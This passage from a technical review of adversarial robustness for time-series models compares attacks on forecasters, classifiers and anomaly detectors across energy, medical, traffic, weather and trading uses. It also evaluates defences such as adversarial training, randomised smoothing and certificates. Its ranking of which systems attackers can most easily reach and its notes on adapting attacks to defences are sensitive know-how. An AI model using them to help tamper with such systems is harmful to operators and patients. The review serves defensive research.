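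Some detectors seem much harder to fool. *CITADEL* (2026) describes a system that detects radio jamming in industrial wireless networks. At ε = 0.10, PGD with 100 steps got past its first stage less than 0.7% of the time. This is because a jammer has to disrupt the signal to do harm, and hiding that disruption would require changes it can't realistically produce.

*SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025) reports similarly strong results for a detector of false data in vehicle networks. After adversarial training, its accuracy was 99.47% both on ordinary test data and under BIM. Because the figures are identical, the attack may simply have failed, and query-based tests of both systems would help to determine whether it did.

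### Comparing the applications

The table combines these results with those for energy. "Not measured" means that the main experiments for that application didn't test the component.

| Application | Sensitivity | Access | Detection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | Error six to eight times as large with changes of up to 4°F | Weather data from outside the operator's systems | Not measured | Higher costs and power cuts in simulations |
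| Wind power | Error almost nine times as large for a national model, but less than a fifth larger for single wind farms, at 0.5 m/s | Weather data from outside the operator's systems | Not measured | Not measured |
| Heart traces | 74% of normal traces misread | Direct access to the data | Likely if a clinician checks the trace | Wrong diagnosis |
| Brain signals | Accuracy often below chance | Control of the device or its software | Changes barely visible | Wrong letter or command |
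| Blood glucose | Hard to separate from a correct response to false data | Control of the phone | A range check would fail | Dangerous insulin dose |
| Road traffic | Error up 211% in one network and 25% in another, with 10% of sensors altered | Some road sensors | Not measured, but the changes are large | Not measured |
| Weather | Temperature up 24.6°C with 0.25% more noise | Satellite data and the model's parameters | About 3% or less in a statistical test | Missed or false disaster warnings |
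| Trading | Accuracy down 15 to 29 points for Ford and 2 to 8 for Nvidia | Open to any trader with enough capital | Orders under 1% of the book for Ford, but may resemble spoofing | Trading losses, not measured |
| Industrial faults | Accuracy down 29 points at 0.015 standard deviations | The plant's data network | From 0% to 100%, depending on the disturbance and detector | Missed alarm |

The clearest way to rank applications is by how easily an attacker could gain access. Trading is the most exposed, because placing orders is a normal use of the market. Demand and wind forecasts come next, because they rely on outside data that an attacker might intercept. Medical and industrial applications are the least exposed, because attacking them requires control of a device or a private network. This ranking reflects the studies' assumptions, and nobody has measured how hard it would be to gain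 access in each case.

Sensitivity can't be ranked across applications. A misread heart trace, a 25-degree temperature error and a wrong price prediction have no common unit, and neither do perturbations in microvolts, dollars and satellite noise. Even two 29-point drops in accuracy are not equivalent, because the fault classifier started at 89% on a task with 28 faults and normal operation as possible answers, while the Ford model started only three points above guessing.

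Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. Attacks of the same size affected the Bay Area traffic model more than the Los Angeles one, and an attacker with the same capital could disrupt predictions for Ford more easily than for Nvidia. But these differences are as large as many of the differences between applications, and error also varied widely between datasets in the tests of pretrained forecasters, so one model or dataset doesn't represent a whole field well.

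The evidence is strongest for weather and electricity demand forecasts being both highly sensitive to attack and likely to have serious consequences when wrong. The measured detection rate for attacks on weather forecasts is very low, but these attacks require access that is harder to obtain. Access looks easier for demand forecasts, but without a detection rate for them, we can't reliably say which of the two is more exposed.

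## How much accuracy can defences preserve at a given perturbation size?

On the 128 UCR datasets, the best defence that Han tested kept average accuracy at 54% or more at a perturbation budget of 0.1, while the undefended classifier fell to 44%. These figures cover only one budget, and a defence's benefit can grow, shrink or disappear at larger ones. A defence can also raise or lower accuracy on clean data.

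### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on clean data. Adversarial training looks for those that give the lowest average loss under the worst perturbation:

minimise over θ the average of [max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. An attack such as PGD first perturbs a batch of series to raise the current model's loss. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed series. Each batch needs a new attack, because perturbations that raised the loss under the old parameters may not raise it under the new ones.

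The perturbation budget used in training determines which model is best. Suppose one linear forecaster has a clean error of 0.1 and coefficients whose absolute values sum to 2.4, while another has a clean error of 0.2 and a corresponding sum of 1. The table shows their worst-case absolute errors.

| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
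| Second forecaster | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Adversarial training would produce the first forecaster at a perturbation budget of 0.05 and the second at 0.1. The second has twice the error on clean data, but its advantage keeps growing beyond the training budget because both forecasters' errors increase linearly with perturbation size. A neural network's error can increase nonlinearly, so its protection may not extend beyond the training budget in this way.

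In the wind power experiment, adversarial training cut the national model's error under attack by 83% and raised its clean error by 19%. Adversarial training doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* reports that further training on perturbed data raised the robust accuracy of CERN's collimator classifier by up to 18.6% without lowering its clean accuracy. Anand and Pappas further trained a river-flow forecaster against attacks that avoid an alarm, and its clean error fell by 31%. The extra training may have helped even without the attacks, and the same amount of extra training on clean data would test this.

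### Random changes instead of attacks

Adversarial training is slow because every update requires an attack. Han's version used 40 PGD steps per attack and took 22 times as long as ordinary training. Han proposes a defence that needs less computation and randomly changes the input, for example by adding noise, smoothing the series or setting some values to zero. It keeps making these changes when the classifier is in use.

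One version, the shuffle defence, picks a random kind of change each time the network reads a series. Another, the average defence, trains six networks and averages their outputs. Five each use a different kind of change, and the sixth uses none. Han also tested distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's softened class probabilities. The table shows InceptionTime's accuracy at a budget of 0.1. The SWAP attack raises the second most likely class just above the first.

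| Defence | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD | SWAP | Carlini–Wagner | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 48.6% | 45.3% | 43.7% | 46.3% | 44.6% | 1 |
| Adversarial training | 80.7% | 57.9% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 50.9% | 52.0% | 22 |
| Distillation | 80.8% | 48.0% | 48.3% | 45.7% | 58.0% | 57.1% | 3.1 |
| Shuffle defence | 62.1% | 58.9% | 53.9% | 54.3% | 57.3% | 53.2% | 1.3 |
| Average defence | 83.9% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% | 6.5 |

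The average defence took 29% as long to train as adversarial training and was more accurate on clean data and under every attack except BIM. Some of its advantage may come from averaging six networks. Comparing it with an average of six undefended networks would show how much the random changes contribute.

The shuffle defence lost at most nine points of accuracy under attack, by far the least of the five, but only because its accuracy was just 62% before the attack. Its stability is of little use because its accuracy is low throughout. Even the average defence lost 30 points under BIM.

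### Defences that help at different budgets

A forecaster that takes several related series as input can be attacked through any of them. In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) distorted the forecasts of two road traffic series by altering only other series in the same group of ten. They compared three defences. The first adds noise to the training data. The second, randomised smoothing, does the same and also averages forecasts over noisy copies of the input. The third, mini-max, trains the forecaster against a second network that learns to generate perturbations.

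The table shows the quantile loss, which measures the accuracy of the whole predicted range. Lower is better.

| Series altered, at most | No defence | Noise in training | Randomised smoothing | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| 1 | 0.219 | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.215 | 0.188 | 0.189 | 0.169 |
| 5 | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.265 | 0.169 |
| 7 | 0.362 | 0.360 | 0.354 | 0.178 |

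All three defences improved the clean forecasts. Noise and smoothing worked best when the attacker could alter at most one series, but made almost no difference at seven, where mini-max halved the loss. On electricity data, mini-max was still the best of the three at seven altered series, but it reduced the loss only from 0.669 to 0.651.

### Models that keep changing

Another approach is to keep a pool of slightly different models and choose some at random for each forecast, so the attacker doesn't know which ones to target. In *MorphStrata*, Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026) copied a trained transformer, added random noise to each copy's weights and then trained each copy adversarially. One version adds noise to all the weights, while the version they propose adds it to only one part of each copy, such as the attention layers. The table shows the RMSE on data scaled to between 0 and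 1.

| Data | Attack | ε | No defence | Noise in all weights | Noise in one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | FGSM | 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.046 | 0.108 |
| Weather | FGSM | 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.072 | 0.303 |
| Weather | BIM | 0.1 | 0.128 | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| Weather | BIM | 0.5 | 0.434 | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| Home appliances | BIM | 0.1 | 0.306 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Home appliances | BIM | 0.5 | 3.865 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

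The study's headline result is the 98% reduction in the last row. The undefended forecasts in that row were off by nearly four times the range of the data, so clipping them to that range would alone have removed most of the error.

On the weather data, both pools did worse than no defence under BIM at ε = 0.1. With noise in one part, the error under FGSM at ε = 0.5 was almost double the undefended error. This version of FGSM adds random noise of up to ε and then takes one gradient step of 0.02, so the result mostly reflects poor tolerance of noise.

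The pools' errors under BIM hardly changed when the perturbation budget grew fivefold, to half the range of the data. The models may have learned to ignore most of their recent input, or the attack may have failed. Comparing their errors with those of a constant forecast would help show which happened. The defence took 6 to 91 times as long to train as the undefended model.

### Randomised smoothing step by step

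None of the defences above rules out a successful attack that nobody has tried. Randomised smoothing can do so for small enough perturbations, and it works with any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the series and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
2. Classify each copy and return the most common label.
3. Use the votes to calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of the probability that a noisy copy gets that label.
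4. If p is above ½, the certified L2 radius is σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32, and no perturbation with a smaller L2 length can change the answer.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the series, and a perturbation moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, the 10% of copies with other labels all lie beyond a flat boundary 1.28σ from the centre. If the cloud moves towards that boundary by up to 1.28σ, at least half of it stays on the original side, so the label keeps a probability of at least ½. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives this as the condition for robustness and credits the L2 certificate to Cohen and colleagues in 2019.

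*Position* (2025) gives a more general formula that also uses p₂, a cautious upper estimate for the runner-up label:

radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

If p₂ = 1 − p, this reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p).

For long series, the radius covers only small changes per step. If the attacker changes all 96 steps of a series equally, a radius of 0.32 guarantees the answer only for changes of up to 0.32/√96 ≈ 0.033 per step. The common L∞ budget of 0.1 allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 0.98. Certifying that length with p = 0.9 would take σ = 0.76, so the model would have to classify series with added noise of about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

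The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if 1,000 copies all get the same label, p is only about 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, so the radius can't exceed about 2.5σ. The guarantee has a 0.1% chance of being wrong because it relies on random samples.

### Larger radii and lower accuracy

In *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to enlarge the radius without adding more noise. They trained one network on series with about 10% of the steps set to zero. When classifying, they applied five fixed patterns of zeros to each noisy copy and averaged the outputs. Averaging makes the votes more consistent, which raises p, and training one network takes about a fifth as long as training five. The table shows results for InceptionTime.

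| Dataset | σ | Average radius, ordinary smoothing | Accuracy | Average radius, self-ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 0.1 | 0.144 | 82.1% | 0.146 | 81.0% |
| | 0.4 | 0.243 | 59.5% | 0.540 | 60.4% |
| | 1.6 | 3.228 | 54.8% | 3.752 | 54.5% |
| CricketX | 0.1 | 0.230 | 82.3% | 0.232 | 84.4% |
| | 0.4 | 0.814 | 83.1% | 0.874 | 81.5% |
| | 1.6 | 2.078 | 78.5% | 2.182 | 74.4% |

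On CricketX, a dataset of arm movements, the self-ensemble's largest average radius is equivalent to a change of 0.126 at each of the 300 steps. Clean accuracy at that setting was ten points lower than at σ = 0.1.

The certified radii above 3 on ChlorineConcentration don't show that the network is accurate at that perturbation size, because a certificate guarantees that the predicted label won't change, even if that label is wrong. Some series from different classes in this dataset are within 0.3 of each other, so a classifier can't label both correctly and have a radius above 0.15 for each. The network probably gave most series the same label.

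Dong and colleagues also attacked the networks with an L2 version of PGD. The table shows the share of successful attacks, with σ = 0.4 for the smoothed networks.

| L2 budget | Chlorine, undefended | Chlorine, smoothed | Chlorine, self-ensemble | CricketX, undefended | CricketX, smoothed | CricketX, self-ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 55% | 26% | 22% | 12% | 9% |
| 0.50 | 99% | 79% | 50% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
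| 0.75 | 100% | 93% | 71% | 57% | 24% | 31% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 96% | 87% | 67% | 32% | 39% |

Between the smallest and largest perturbation budgets, the benefit of ordinary smoothing shrank from 43 points to 4 on ChlorineConcentration but grew from 10 points to 35 on CricketX.

### What a guarantee means for a forecast

Almost any perturbation moves a forecast slightly, so a certificate can only guarantee a limit on how far the forecast moves. In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) extended randomised smoothing to forecasters that predict a range of values. They measured movement by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between matching quantiles (such as the medians or 90th percentiles) of two predicted distributions.

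Their bound has a simple form if the smoothed forecast for one step follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A very small perturbation of L2 length ‖δ‖ can then move the quantiles by an average of at most about

(s/σ) × ‖δ‖

A perturbation of length 0.01 can move them by about 0.02 when s = 0.5 and σ = 0.25. The guarantee weakens as the forecast becomes more uncertain.

Liu, Park and colleagues proved a bound for several series at once that holds for perturbations of any size. For d series, the predicted probability that the series stay below any chosen set of values changes by at most √d × ‖δ‖/σ. With ten series and σ = 0.25, the bound is about 13 percentage points for a perturbation of length 0.01. At a length of 0.08, it exceeds 100 points and so no longer limits the change.

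These bounds limit how far a perturbation can move a forecast, not the forecast's error, so a forecast that is already wrong can have a strong guarantee. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) explains that centring its certificate on the model's prediction is practical because the prediction, unlike the true value, is available when the model is in use.

*TrajRS* (2026), which covers pedestrian path forecasts, certifies the error instead. It counts a forecast as successful if it is within a safety threshold of the true path, and uses smoothing to certify that a successful forecast stays successful. This requires the true path, so the method can evaluate a model on past data but can't certify a new forecast.

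Smoothing also doesn't make every forecaster less sensitive to attacks. With a linear forecaster, the added noise averages out, so an attack moves the smoothed forecast exactly as far as it moves the original. Smoothing helps only if nearby inputs give sharply different forecasts.

In tests on DeepAR, a recurrent forecaster, Yoon and colleagues found that smoothing usually reduced the error under moderate and large perturbations but could slightly increase it under small ones. Smoothing can protect an existing model without retraining. Adding noise to the training data tended to help at every perturbation size and often improved forecasts on unperturbed data too, but it offers no guarantee by itself. Combining the two methods often gave the lowest error under large perturbations.

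### Certificates that allow for shifts in time

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues developed a robustness certificate for anomaly detectors, measured in dynamic time warping (DTW) distance. The defence takes the median anomaly score over 1,000 noisy copies of a window, because a few extreme scores could distort an average. This gives an L2 radius within which perturbations can't change the decision.

The conversion from r to a DTW distance uses a band around the series. At each time step, the band runs from the lowest to the highest value within four steps on either side. Changes inside the band may add nothing to the DTW distance, because DTW can match a changed value to a nearby value in the original series. Let R be the L2 norm of the largest change that fits inside the band. If r is no larger than R, the certified DTW distance is zero.

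Series that change quickly have wide bands, which makes them hard to certify. If every value in a 50-step window can move by 0.2 inside its band, R is 0.2 × √50 = 1.41. With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 copies, r can't exceed about 1.23, so the method can't certify that window.

When r is larger than R, the published formula for the certified distance appears too generous. With M for the largest change that fits inside the band at any single step, it is

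√(M² + r² − R²) − M

This is correct if the attacker leaves the band at only one step. An attacker who leaves it at many steps can go beyond r with a smaller total outside the band, and the argument supports a distance of only r − R. With r = 0.5, R = 0.3 and M = 0.05, the formula gives 0.35 instead of 0.20. The published radii may therefore be too large, although some may still hold because the true DTW distance can be greater than the part outside the band.

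The table shows some of the results at σ = 0.5. The F1 score combines the share of anomalies a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Dataset and detector | F1 without defence | F1 with defence | Average DTW radius | Windows certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS-TS-WATER, DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.189 | 99.5% |
| SMAP, COUTA | 0.794 | 0.961 | 0.037 | 51.1% |
| MSL, COUTA | 0.911 | 0.706 | 0.057 | 55.9% |
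| UCR-1, COUTA | 0.672 | 0.949 | 0.177 | 69.4% |
| NIPS-TS-CREDITCARD, COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 0.232 | 99.9% |

The credit card detector has the highest average radius and certified share in the table but is almost useless. On UCR-1, raising σ from 0.5 to 2 tripled the average radius to 0.541 and lowered the F1 score from 0.949 to 0.821.

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues then attacked COUTA with perturbations of up to 1.0 in DTW distance. On UCR-1, the F1 score was 0.084 without a defence, 0.761 with ordinary L2 smoothing and 0.948 with their method. Converting a radius to DTW distance doesn't change a detector's decisions, so the gain over L2 smoothing must come from elsewhere in the method, perhaps the median or a step that removes noise from the copies.

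### The gap between certificates and attacks

A certificate gives a lower limit on the true robustness curve because it includes only answers proven safe, while an attack gives an upper limit. If 60% of series have answers that are both certified and correct at some budget, and 75% stay correct under an attack, true robust accuracy at that budget is between 60% and 75%.

A defence's score under attack can be much higher than the score it guarantees. On UCR-1, the F1 score of 0.948 under attack is almost the same as on clean data. But the largest radius the method certified there at σ = 0.5 was 0.413, so it gives no guarantee at a DTW distance of 1.0. The worst-case score at that distance could be anywhere from 0 to 0.948.

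Stronger attacks lower the upper limit on accuracy at a given perturbation size, and tighter proofs raise the lower limit. Complete verification would close the gap by finding the exact accuracy, but *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* notes that it is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. That study therefore relies on attacks.

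### Why attacks must adapt to the defence

A defence can defeat a standard attack without making the model much more robust, for instance by hiding the gradients. In Han's tests, distillation beat adversarial training by five to seven points under SWAP and Carlini–Wagner but lost to it by eight to ten under FGSM, BIM and PGD. Someone who tested only SWAP and Carlini–Wagner would have chosen distillation and missed its larger deficit under the other three attacks. Dong and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the distillation process may adapt to it.

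An attack adapted to a randomised defence averages the gradient over many random draws before each step. A fair test of the shuffle defence needs such an attack, because Han says the defence works partly by disrupting gradients. PGD's 1,000 small steps already average out some of the randomness, but each step uses only the sign of one noisy gradient. Testing the defences against perturbations made for an undefended network would also be useful, especially for the average defence, since one of its six networks has no defence.

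The same applies to a pool of changing models. Bhardwaj and colleagues define the ideal attack as the perturbation that maximises average loss over the pool, but leave adaptive attacks to future work. All the models in their pool are copies of one original, so a perturbation that fools several may well fool the rest.

A certificate holds against adapted attacks too, but only for the kind of perturbation it covers, so an attacker can respond by choosing another kind. When Liu, Alpcan and colleagues used a DTW attack on MSL, a dataset of spacecraft telemetry, the detector with L2 smoothing had an F1 score of 0.672, slightly worse than the undefended detector's 0.694.
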